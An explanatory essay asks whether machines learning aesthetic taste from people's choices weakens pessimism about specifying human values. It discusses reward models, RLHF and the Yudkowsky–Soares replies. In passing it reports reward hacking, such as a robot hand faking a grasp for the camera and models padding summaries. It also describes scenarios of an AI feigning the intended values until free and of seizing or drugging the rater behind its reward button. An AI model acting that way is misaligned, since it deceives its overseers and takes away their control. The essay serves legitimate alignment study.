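# Aesthetic preference learning as evidence about learning hard-to-specify human values

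## What is being compared: taste, values and learning from preferences

Aesthetic preference learning trains computer models on people's choices between images, stories or designs to predict which of two new items people would prefer. For example, a person looks at two pictures of a harbour at dusk and picks the one on the left. She is sure of her choice but can say little about why, beyond something vague about the light. Many other people make similar choices between other pictures. A model trained on these pictures and choices, with no list of criteria, then predicts her next choice better than chance.

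Nobody has managed to write down what humans care about in a form that a machine could follow, and some writers on AI conclude that it will be very hard to get a powerful AI to pursue anything people would want. Taste seems to be a small instance of the same difficulty, because people act on their taste but cannot state it. If a machine can still learn taste from examples, the rest of human value may be less out of reach than those writers think. Whether this inference holds depends on exactly what they claimed and what the machine has learned.

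### Complexity and fragility

Complexity-of-value pessimism is the view that giving a powerful AI an acceptable objective is very hard because human value is both complex and fragile. *Complexity of value* is the thesis that what humans value has no short description, so no simple rule captures it. *Fragility of value* is the thesis that a future optimised for some objective loses almost all its worth if that objective omits part of human value or gets it wrong. It is easy to argue against one thesis and believe one has answered the other.

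Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopaedia-style entry edited by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, argues that human values are complex. It draws on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Freedom does not reduce to happiness, although it tends to make people happier and so can look like a mere means to it. A powerful enough machine that pursued only happiness would have no use for freedom, because it could produce more happiness by building brains and setting them to maximum pleasure. Similar tests rule out most of the other reductions people propose.

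The entry contrasts this with factual reasoning, which does seem to have a compact core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. A mind that learns to answer some factual questions may pick up that core and then answer very different ones. If value has no such core, a machine that behaves well on some problems may still do the wrong thing on a new one.

All this concerns an AI that must be complete when its makers finish it and can't observe humans afterward. Arbital concludes that an AI has to learn complex values because nobody can hand-code them. A model that learns taste from people's choices is therefore an example of this approach, not a counterexample to the complexity thesis. It would count against the thesis only if someone examined the model and found that it used a short rule.

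Fragility is the separate claim that a nearly complete specification of human value can still lose almost all of the value. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time, a result worth almost nothing even though nearly every part of the specification was correct. Arbital gives a numerical example in which an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them may produce none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it, because the missing 50 contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the life.

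The complexity of human values supports the claim that nobody can write the objective by hand, but a learned approximation could still be good enough. If values are fragile, the approximation is not good enough, and this is a problem for learning because a set of examples may never include the cases that would settle the last 50 bytes. Fragility also explains why Arbital calls for some way to correct an AI after a mistake.

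Boredom also illustrates complexity, because there is no obvious rule for what counts as "the same thing". *In Praise of Boredom*, a companion essay from January 2009, points out that nobody wants to get bored with breathing. In MinibearRex's (2013) summary of the argument, people do want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game, and changing the shade of the pixels does not make it a new game.

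Yudkowsky claims that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal, not that all of them would be. His thesis also depends on a powerful optimiser. One commenter on the essay at LessWrong accepted that relentless pursuit of an imprecise goal would lead to a dull universe, but thought this possible only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else. On this view, the conclusion does not follow in a world of many competing agents.

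### Why taste counts as hard to specify

*Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) gives the classic argument that taste can't be reduced to a checklist. Sibley distinguished remarks about art that anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can make (the painting uses pale colours, the figures kneel) from those that need sensitivity (the painting is delicate, or serene, or lacks balance). He called terms of the second kind aesthetic terms, and claimed that no list of non-aesthetic features, however long, can guarantee that an aesthetic term applies.

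The word "intelligent" has no strict definition, but if a person can follow complicated instructions, master facts and solve hard problems, at some point nobody can deny that it fits. No similar list of features guarantees that something is "delicate". A vase may be pale pink, gently curved and lightly mottled and still be insipid. The features that typically go with delicacy are almost the same as those that go with being washed out, and a colour that makes one picture can spoil another. Sibley did accept that features can rule a term out. For example, a picture entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. He also insisted that the difficulty of applying such terms from features was neither a shortage of words nor "simply a question of extreme complexity".

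That last remark makes his claim different from complexity of value, and in one way stronger. But the claim is about what a description can justify a person in saying. It leaves open whether some function, far too long for anyone to state, takes the colours and lines of a picture and returns the right verdict. Sibley held that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features, which is roughly what such a function would need. He doubted that induction could reliably lead anyone to the right verdicts. He imagined a man without sensitivity who works out generalisations by shrewd observation and is often right, and predicted that a slight change in an object could ruin the man's calculations at any time. This is close to a forecast that slight changes could also make preference models fail, which may turn out to be false.

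Sibley's argument also does not apply directly to preference learning. By "taste" he meant the ability to discern qualities such as delicacy, and he expressly set aside personal liking, which is what preference models learn from. If people like a vase partly because it is delicate, and there is no checklist for "delicate", then there is no checklist for what they like either. But someone can see that a vase is delicate and still not want it in the house, so modeling what people like is not enough to model discernment.

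The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His standard example was recognising a face, which nearly everyone can do and hardly anyone can explain. Similarly, a tacit preference is one that shows in people's choices but that they cannot fully put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a quantity in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They train one model directly on texts and people's judgments of them, and limit another to criteria that can be written as rubrics or programs. The *articulability gap* is how much better the first model predicts the judgments. They do not call the gap tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because their tests only rule out rival explanations.

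Psychologists have found that people readily give reasons for their judgements and that these reasons are often wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked. In another study, 152 students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a paragraph about the mess in a baby's crib. Removing the paragraph made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

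Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that self-reports are sometimes right, when the real cause is obvious. The stocking study is still disputed, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread it because they misunderstand what introspection is supposed to access.

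The study also shows a problem with learning preferences from choices, which do not reflect taste alone. A model trained on those shoppers' choices, with each pair's position on the table as an input, would learn to rate stockings higher the further right they lay.

Asking people for their reasons can even change their preference. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: two of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half the students, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the control group wrote about their degree subject and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and, with the experimenter out of the room, chose one to take home. In the control group,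 20 of 21 (95 per cent) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of 22 (64 per cent) of those who had given reasons.

About 25 days later, a caller who did not know which group each student had been in reached 40 of them and asked, among other things, whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues favour the explanation that a cat poster's merits are easier to put into words than a Monet's, so students persuaded themselves that they liked the cat, and their usual taste returned later. The ratings fit this, since the attitude implied by a student's written reasons correlated 0.93 on average with the ratings she then gave. The sample is small, though, and only six of the 40 had both given reasons and taken a humorous poster. The loss of satisfaction was also larger among students with little training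 in art, although one of the two tests of that difference fell short of significance.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that students who analysed why they liked various strawberry jams gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings than those of students who just rated the jams. Interviewing people about their taste may therefore produce a list that is incomplete and also describes a slightly different taste from the one they normally have, which is a fair reason to learn from their choices instead.

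### From picks to a score

The usual way to turn picks into a score is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item gets a number, written s_A for item A and s_B for item B. The probability that a person picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

Suppose A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4. The exponent is 1.4 − 2.4 = −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 73 per cent of the time. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent.

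Training starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them until the model makes the picks people made as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each pick is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, so picking B leads to a larger adjustment. In current systems, a neural network computes the score from the picture, so training adjusts the network, which can then score pictures nobody has rated. The result is a *preference model*. Engineers call it a *reward model* when they use its score for training.

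The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a high score means that an item is better than the others but does not guarantee that it is good. Giving each item a single score also assumes that preferences are consistent. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 88 per cent of the time, even if people's actual choices don't fit that pattern. And when a single model pools many people, half of whom love A and half of whom love B, it gives the two items equal scores, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

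The score has three uses. It can *predict* which picture people will prefer. It can *select* a picture, as when a system makes twenty and shows the user only the one with the highest score. It can also *train a generator*, which means repeatedly adjusting an image-making model so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring pictures.

The same model's scoring errors have very different effects in these uses. In prediction, a score that is far too high for one picture is one wrong guess. Selection picks the pictures with high scores, so it tends to pick those whose scores are too high. Training can lead the generator to produce kinds of picture that no rater ever saw, where over-optimisation becomes possible (the score keeps rising while the pictures stop improving or get worse).

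### Predicting a value, specifying it and acting on it

When people say that a machine has learned a value, they may mean that it can predict which options are better by that value. They may also mean that a system can optimise hard for those predictions and still deliver what people wanted. Or they may mean that the value guides the system's own choices. Debates about taste often shift between these meanings unnoticed.

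Someone can predict judgments of taste without acting on them. Sibley's shrewd observer may guess correctly, but he has no more reason to choose tasteful objects for himself than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places. A swindler may likewise have an excellent sense of what collectors admire without choosing by it himself. Arbital applies the idea to morals and advises suspicion of an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere, because it has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Someone can also act on good taste without being able to predict other people's judgments. For example, a painter may have superb taste and no idea what the public will pick.

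Specifying a value falls between predicting people's choices and training a system to pursue that value. A model might predict 95 choices in 100 and still be a poor objective if its errors are where a strong optimiser would search for high scores. Even a well-specified objective does not determine what a system trained on it will end up pursuing.

An image generator trained on a reward model embodies a prediction of taste, its makers used that prediction as the objective, and it produces pictures that people like. This doesn't show that it acts on taste as a value, because all it does is make pictures. A system that acts on a value would differ from one that merely scores well on it when it had to choose between a beautiful picture and something else it could get by other means, and the generator never faces that choice.

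## The case that learned taste weakens pessimism

The argument from taste has four steps:

1. Taste has the features that make human value look impossible to specify. It has many parts, no short rule captures it, and even people with excellent taste can't fully explain their choices.
2. Machine-learning systems have nevertheless learned much of it from examples of what people like.
3. So those features do not by themselves stop a machine from learning something.
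4. So anyone whose pessimism about AI rests on those features should become less pessimistic.

One counterexample is enough to support the inference to step 3. If the lack of a short rule were enough to stop a machine from learning something, no machine could have learned taste. This holds whether or not taste is as important or as complicated as morality. The inference to step 4 is weaker, because people are pessimistic about AI for several reasons and the argument addresses only some of them.

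Most of the support for step 1 comes from Sibley and from the experiments on people's reasons for their choices. The claim that taste has many parts is less secure. Beauty is a single entry on Frankena's list, so a pessimist could reply that taste is one part of human value and not a small copy of the whole. The argument still holds if even taste has no short rule, but then it doesn't explain how a machine would learn to weigh the parts of human value against each other.

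### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The method behind step 2 became prominent through an experiment with simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Normally somebody has to write the reward as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a reward model trained on a person's choices.

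"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes training a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip. The robot starts by moving at random. Periodically, a person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. She can also answer that they are equally good or that she can't compare them. A reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the sum is the clip's score. Training fits the scores to her answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, on the assumption that one answer in ten is random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Meanwhile, the robot learns to move in ways that score higher, and the person compares clips of its new movements.

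After 900 comparisons, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The comparisons took less than an hour in total, or about four seconds each. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the public announcement of the work, also reports 900 comparisons and adds that the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background.

It would be wrong to conclude that nobody could have written a reward for a backflip. OpenAI's staff did write one, in two hours, and published it:

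reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Here "backroll" is how fast the robot rotates backwards, and the bracket increases the reward if the robot is also high up, working its joints and travelling backwards. A robot trained on this formula does flip, though OpenAI judged the result a lot less elegant than the flip learned from comparisons. The experiment is evidence that a person who can recognise what she wants doesn't have to find the formula. It doesn't show that a machine can learn something with no short rule, because a backflip has one, though the elegance that the formula missed is closer to taste.

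The backflip was also an easy test because the researchers gave the feedback themselves. On most of the standard robot tasks, they used contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips. Robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues also found that the feedback had to continue during training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. The early comparisons had taught the model only part of the goal. The researchers still hoped that the method would eventually put powerful systems "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

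### From robots to poems

Applying the method to taste took little new theory. *GPT-2 preference learning*, an essay on Gwern.net, proposes using it for poetry, so that a program learns from people's judgments of poems and nobody has to invent "some nonexistent definition of good poetry". The proposal states an aim and is not evidence that the method would work.

In 2019 OpenAI applied the method to text. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* reports that a language model with 774 million parameters learned to match the preferences of the people hired to compare its outputs. When the task was to summarise an article, those people preferred sentences copied from it, because OpenAI had asked them only to ensure accuracy, so the model learned to copy. It had learned the preferences in the data, which were not the ones OpenAI had in mind. The result supports step 2, but the same mismatch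 can occur with any value that people teach through examples.

Engineers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that they rely on preference data because they can't write down precisely what people want from a model's outputs. *Lecture 8*, from the accompanying course, describes preferences as what people use when there is no right answer, and its first example is "Which poem is better?" The lecture also calls preferences an imperfect way of formulating the problem. Still, the method is now standard in the field, and it assumes that people can teach a machine things they can't define.

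In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues extended this assumption from robots and games to the general problem of making AI systems do what their users intend. They assume that a machine can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They reason that most people manage to work out what others want, although this involves many fuzzy concepts, and that machine learning has done well with fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog, when it has enough labelled examples. They add that some intentions may have no crisp definition, in which case learning may be the only option. Step 3 is their working assumption, and they acknowledge that the approach may fail.

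They also give a short proof that a suitable reward exists if at least one course of action avoids every kind of behaviour the user would object to. The reward is given every few steps, if and only if the system's actions so far belong to the set of all such courses of action, and this makes the best-scoring behaviour acceptable. The proof doesn't show how to find the reward, because it assumes that the set is known. But it does show that a suitable reward function can exist whether or not anyone can write it down, and a learning system only has to approximate the function.

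How good an approximation has to be is another matter, and the words "sufficiently high accuracy" leave it open.

### How close is close enough

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives the most direct reply to fragility in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She offers it as one of many possible gaps in the argument that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and she allows that someone may be able to fill a given gap.

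Yudkowsky's examples of fragility leave out a whole component of value, such as boredom. Grace points out that human faces are fragile by the same standard, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a program trained on photographs of faces almost never does. Grace thinks that leaving out boredom is the same kind of mistake, made by a person trying to write down human values from memory. She guesses that writing them down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. A system fitted to many examples would be more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and she doesn't think we can learn much about such errors from examples in which a component is missing entirely.

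Her question is then about the size of *d*, the distance between human values and the values an AI has after training. This distance will rarely be zero, but she argues that it may not have to be. People differ in their values, and would probably still differ after long reflection, so "human values" covers a region rather than a point. A future controlled by an AI whose values fell within that region would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other person.

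Omitting one part of a value can do far more damage than getting every part slightly wrong. Suppose, as a toy model, that the worth of a future is the product of ten components, each scored from 0 to 1. If one component is missing, the product is 0, however good the rest are. If all ten are present but score 0.98 each, the product is about 0.82. With 100 components at 0.98, it is only about 0.13. So a value can be fragile in Yudkowsky's sense and still tolerate small errors, but how small they must be depends on how many components it has and how they combine, both of which are unknown.

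Grace lists two things that could make *d* larger. First, a limited number of examples will leave some gap between the true values and the learned ones, although more data should narrow it. Second, training could produce a system that has its own goals, understands its situation, and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and Grace accepts that *d* would probably be unacceptably large. If developers avoid producing such a system, she thinks it plausible that *d* is very small. Her argument therefore supports step 4 only if developers do avoid this, and the success of face generators does not show that they will.

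The argument also depends on the errors staying about as small as they were in training. A system that optimises hard may find the cases where the errors are largest, and critics of the comparison have asked which of all possible images a face model would rate as most face-like.

A 2019 version of this argument put more weight on how quickly AI gains influence. If one AI suddenly takes over the world and keeps its values forever, even a small error in those values could matter a great deal. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can keep modifying and replacing them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors fast enough. Companies and political systems already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure partly restrain them. The 2019 version also gave a reason to doubt that writing values down by hand would go as badly as the examples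 suggest. Those examples typically come from one author spending an hour imagining what someone else would overlook, while a hundred people working for a hundred years might produce a fairly accurate description.

A face generator learns from photographs, so its output can be checked against what real faces look like. Beauty, at least in the sense of what people like to look at, depends only on human responses. A preference model has to learn from those responses alone, as a machine that learned other human values probably would, so its success is more relevant to learning values than a face generator's. But that success is also harder to verify, because the only check on a model of people's responses is more of their responses. A model that had picked up the stocking shoppers' bias towards the right would pass any test of how well it predicted their choices.

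### Moral judgment in language models

So far the argument applies to moral values only by analogy. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023, some writers on AI began to argue for step 4 using the model's moral judgment as direct evidence. GPT-4 usually answers reasonably when someone describes an action and asks whether it is right, and it generally does what people mean by their instructions, not just what they literally say.

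The argument concerns whether a model reports human values as well as whether it understands them, because a machine that understood them but lied or stayed silent would be no use as a guide. GPT-4 gives its judgments in plain text to anyone who asks. In principle, engineers could use a later model of this kind as a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgment of how good it is, and then build another system to pursue the outcomes it rates highly. Writers on AI risk call the task of producing such a function *value identification*. The claim is that language models are on the way to doing this task about as well as an ordinary person.

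Some of the pessimists' own examples require only an ordinary person's judgment, though that may seem a low standard for a machine that could reshape the world. Yudkowsky once illustrated the problem of specifying human values with a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and can do so by throwing her out. Any ordinary person could have explained what was wrong with that, and GPT-4 can explain it too.

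According to this argument, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected difficulty both in obtaining a function that matches human judgment and in getting an AI to care about maximising it, and only the first now looks easier. Proponents do not claim that MIRI expected an advanced AI to fail to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about those values. MIRI's researchers answer that getting an AI to care was always the hard part.

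*Varieties of doom*, an essay on the different ways AI could go badly, argues that AIs will probably understand the intended meaning of the goals people give them before they become superintelligent (far more capable than any human). If so, developers could use that understanding while they can still change the system, which they could no longer do once it was superintelligent.

GPT-4 is evidence mainly about moral judgments that people can articulate, while learned taste is evidence about tacit preferences, most of which have little to do with morality. People state and defend their moral judgments in print all the time, so a language model can learn many of them from text, whereas a preference model trained on choices between pictures gets no reasons. Each therefore gives only a partial answer to a pessimist who worries about moral judgments that people make reliably but can't explain.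 The articulability gap, which Spangher and colleagues measure for writing, gives some idea of how much tacit preferences matter in that domain.

### Why judging may be easier than doing

Leike and colleagues also assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Taste fits this assumption well. Few people can paint a good picture of a harbour at dusk, but nearly everyone can choose between two of them. Where the assumption holds, people can train a machine to do things they can't do themselves.

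They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be no easier than giving one. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. This remedy is less attractive for taste, because the students who wrote down reasons for liking a poster were later less happy with the one they chose.

A bolder version of the assumption, from 2024, concerns what happens as AI systems improve. Many pessimists expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does, so that an initially well-behaved system becomes dangerous as it grows more capable. The opposing view is that judging what people want is easier to learn than bringing it about, and so should carry over better.

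Some of the support comes from how reward models are built. A reward model is often a small addition to a large language model, sometimes a single layer, and it needs far less training than the language model did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the language model has already learned most of what it needs to represent what a text says and how people would react to it. Still, it shows that a system with detailed knowledge of the world may need little more to predict human judgments. That supports optimism, since a capable AI would need such knowledge anyway, and people write about what they value so often that the AI would learn much about human values while acquiring it.

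Checking a mathematical proof is also generally much easier than finding one, but the analogy with taste is limited because a proof is correct or incorrect whatever anyone thinks of it, and a poem has no such standard. Children may be a closer comparison. They know what they want, and notice when they haven't got it, long before they are good at getting it.

Uncertainty is also less of a problem for judging than for acting. A system that only judges can rate anything unfamiliar as bad and lose little, but a system that acts has to explore unfamiliar options to find good ones. Rating the unfamiliar as bad works if the model recognises when something is unfamiliar. An acknowledged limit to the case for easy judging is that a system trained directly against a reward model may find flaws in that model.

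Work on summaries suggests that models can learn a lot from judgments that are easy to collect. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* found that a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on people's comparisons, wrote better summaries than a model with 12 billion trained only to imitate examples. People also preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in the data. They tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed.

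But judging is easy only if the judge can see what matters. In one of OpenAI's early robot tests, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Less is hidden from people judging a picture, because they are judging how it looks.

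### What the argument can claim

Learned taste counts most clearly against the idea that a machine can only have a value if somebody defines it first. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language contains the word, so the programmer must define it, but defining it in terms of enjoyment or human nature only introduces more words that need definitions. The definition must eventually be written in mathematical operators and memory addresses. An engineer who wanted to define what makes a vase delicate would face the same task, but nobody has to write that definition to train a preference model on people's choices between vases.

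Bostrom, MIRI and Arbital's editors can't have based their pessimism only on the lack of a definition of human values. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on giving an AI values, lists writing them by hand as one option alongside reinforcement learning and a kind of artificial evolution. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by its researcher Nate Soares, describes methods for building a system that would learn what to value, and highlights the problems left open when it learns from labelled examples.

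Some pessimists did make claims about learning itself, and evidence from taste can count against those too. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) defends the Weak Difficulty Thesis, that it is harder to learn and internalise human values correctly than to learn most other concepts. Its author had earlier made a stronger claim with others at MIRI, but was no longer sure it was justified. If tacit preferences turn out to need no more data than ordinary concepts, the thesis's claim about learning becomes less plausible. This would not weaken its claim about internalising values, because a model can predict what people like without acting on it.

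The version of the argument that requires the least evidence stops at step 3. It requires only some success in learning a preference that no one can define, and even a moderately accurate model of taste would provide that. The model doesn't have to match the best critics or produce scores that are safe to maximise. Learned taste refutes only the inference that if nobody can state a preference, nobody can convey it.

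## The reply that learning was never the doubtful step

The best-known pessimists say they never doubted that a machine could learn what people value. If that is right, evidence that machines can learn aesthetic preferences confirms something they already believed and doesn't affect their reasons for pessimism.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares say they claimed

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay about the genie and the burning building, which people were citing as proof that he and MIRI had once expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called this claim obviously false and pointed out that the essay's main example isn't an AI. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, the length of the shortest program that would fully specify them. That length bears on how much information a machine's goals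 must contain to match human values, but implies nothing about what the machine can understand.

A preference model for pictures is consistent with all of this. Training on people's choices puts a lot of information about taste into the model, as one would expect if taste has no short description. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can put such information into the goals of an AI that acts for itself, and a model that only scores pictures doesn't test whether this is possible.

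Soares gave a similar answer to the argument from GPT-4's moral judgment. He recalls that in late 2021 or early 2022 some people from OpenAI, or perhaps Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models have trouble with ethical questions. He predicted that such questions would be no harder for the models than any others. GPT-4's sensible answers therefore didn't surprise him, and he doesn't count them as much evidence. He also cites his paper on learning what to value, which MIRI announced in 2015. He wrote in its abstract that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act as they intended.

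The abstract supports Soares better than his prediction does. One commenter objected that the dispute is about how far people should have changed their minds between 2007 and 2023. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, came out in 2020, and Soares may have changed his mind mostly before he made his prediction.

Soares thinks it is hard to choose something for a powerful AI to optimise, though he counts this as less than a fifth of the alignment problem (the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend). He doesn't think that answering ethical questions measures progress on it. GPT-4, for example, can correctly answer that someone with a flat tyre should call an ambulance for a woman in labour. He thinks the hard part is to pick out concepts that are still worth having after a very powerful system has optimised for them, and that ordinary people can't do that directly either.

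Soares remembers Yudkowsky illustrating the difficulty with an AI that is unsure whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up. It could find out by making something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing whether they approve. With pictures, the two objectives are unusually close, because a picture that looks good to people already has most of what they wanted from it. A preference model can therefore do well on pictures without learning the distinction that Soares thinks is hard.

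Soares's own proposal is indirection, in which the AI's makers direct it to whatever people would endorse after careful thought, instead of describing what is good. He says that learning values isn't all that hard if indirection works, although the details could still go wrong. Most of his pessimism is about getting an AI to aim at any chosen target.

### Two senses of "human values"

One commenter thought the two sides were talking past each other because they meant different things by "human values". Most people in the discussion meant the answers people give when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation. GPT-4 can give such answers about as well as a random person can.

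MIRI's researchers meant something closer to what people would endorse after ideal reflection. Yudkowsky calls this coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better and had time to work through their disagreements. To find it, a machine would have to come up with moral arguments and concepts that nobody has thought of yet. The commenter judged this to be about as hard as making original scientific discoveries and far beyond GPT-4, but also doubted that the idea is coherent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't settle what later models can do.

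As a rough test of that ability, Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to produce any idea like extrapolated volition, but he called the test only loosely related to the ability that matters.

The optimists reply that an AI with a limited task needs much less than this. To cure cancer without killing the patients, it has to know what people ordinarily count as a cure and as unacceptable harm. Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that aiming for a limited AI instead of one that runs the world by itself might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". By that standard, ordinary moral judgment in a language model is progress on something the pessimists did consider hard.

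Taste also has an ordinary and a reflective sense. A person's ordinary taste is what she picks today, and her reflective taste is what she would like after seeing many more pictures, living with some of them for years and learning what other people see in them. Preference models learn ordinary taste. A model trained on the choices of Parisians in 1870 would have learned the taste of people who had hardly seen an Impressionist painting. This would matter little to someone choosing a picture for a Paris drawing room that year, but a lot to someone deciding what kinds of painting there should be for the next thousand years.

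Reflection is also more than thinking harder about a choice. Writing down reasons, for example, left the students in the poster experiment less happy with their choice. Defining reflective taste therefore requires deciding which kinds of reflection improve taste and which distort it. Defining ideal moral reflection involves the same decision, and a machine can't infer the answer from a record of people's choices.

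### What pessimism predicted

How much learned taste should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was if pessimism is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this exact. Write P for "complexity-of-value pessimism is true" and T for "machines learn much of human taste". Then

Pr(P given T) = Pr(P) × Pr(T given P) / [Pr(P) × Pr(T given P) + Pr(not P) × Pr(T given not P)].

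Suppose someone is initially 70 per cent confident in pessimism and thinks machines had a 90 per cent chance of learning taste if pessimism is false. If she thinks they had only a 30 per cent chance if pessimism is true, the top of the fraction is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the bottom is 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48, so her confidence should fall to about 44 per cent. If she instead puts that chance at 80 per cent, the fraction is 0.56/0.83, and her confidence should fall only to about 67 per cent. These illustrative numbers show how two people can agree about everything machines have learned and still disagree about how much it counts against pessimism.

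The same numbers also determine what she should have concluded if machines had failed to learn taste:

| Chance of learned taste if pessimism is true | Confidence in pessimism after success | Confidence in pessimism after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 94% |
| 80% | 67% | 82% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |

The bottom row gives the optimists' reply. If a pessimist says machines were just as likely to learn taste on her view as on the optimists' view, she doesn't have to change her mind when machines succeed. But she would also have had no reason to become more confident if machines had failed, because failure would have been equally likely on both views too.

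Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, made a similar complaint in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself. His example was "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange behaviour many people took as a bad sign. He argued that anyone who became more worried because of Sydney should become less worried when later assistants don't behave like that. Some people, he said, draw strong conclusions from alignment failures but don't want to learn anything from the ways alignment has been easy, which he thought was probably inconsistent with Bayesian reasoning.

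His complaint applies to pessimists who treat the same kind of evidence differently depending on how it turns out, but not to someone who always expected machines to learn human values easily and act on them badly. She can treat learned taste as nearly irrelevant and a badly behaved AI as important, as long as she would also treat a well-behaved one as important.

The written record of what pessimists expected is mixed. Soares's abstract fits the 80 per cent figure or a higher one. But in 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was conveying the boundaries of categories like "good", that no training data could fully settle them, and that a solution would need more than learning from labelled examples. Arbital's entry on complexity also attributes the difficulty of building a nice AI to the difficulty of specifying niceness. Someone whose pessimism came from those passages could reasonably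 have given learned taste a lower chance, and should now change her mind more than Soares does. Even so, Yudkowsky's concern in 2008 was with borderline cases in a future that nobody has imagined, and a model's success at predicting today's choices between pictures is little evidence about those cases.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

Optimists argue that learning should help with motivation too. A function that reliably rated outcomes might be enormously complicated, but "maximise the output of this function" is a short instruction. The AI would then need to care only about maximising that output, and the complexity of human values would no longer be an obstacle.

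Yudkowsky answers that something physical, such as a person pressing a button, has to deliver the score, because nobody can connect an AI to an abstract function. An AI that experiments will discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, also produces high scores. The optimists expect the people who score to stay in control, because judging a result is easier than producing it and simpler tools can help them check.

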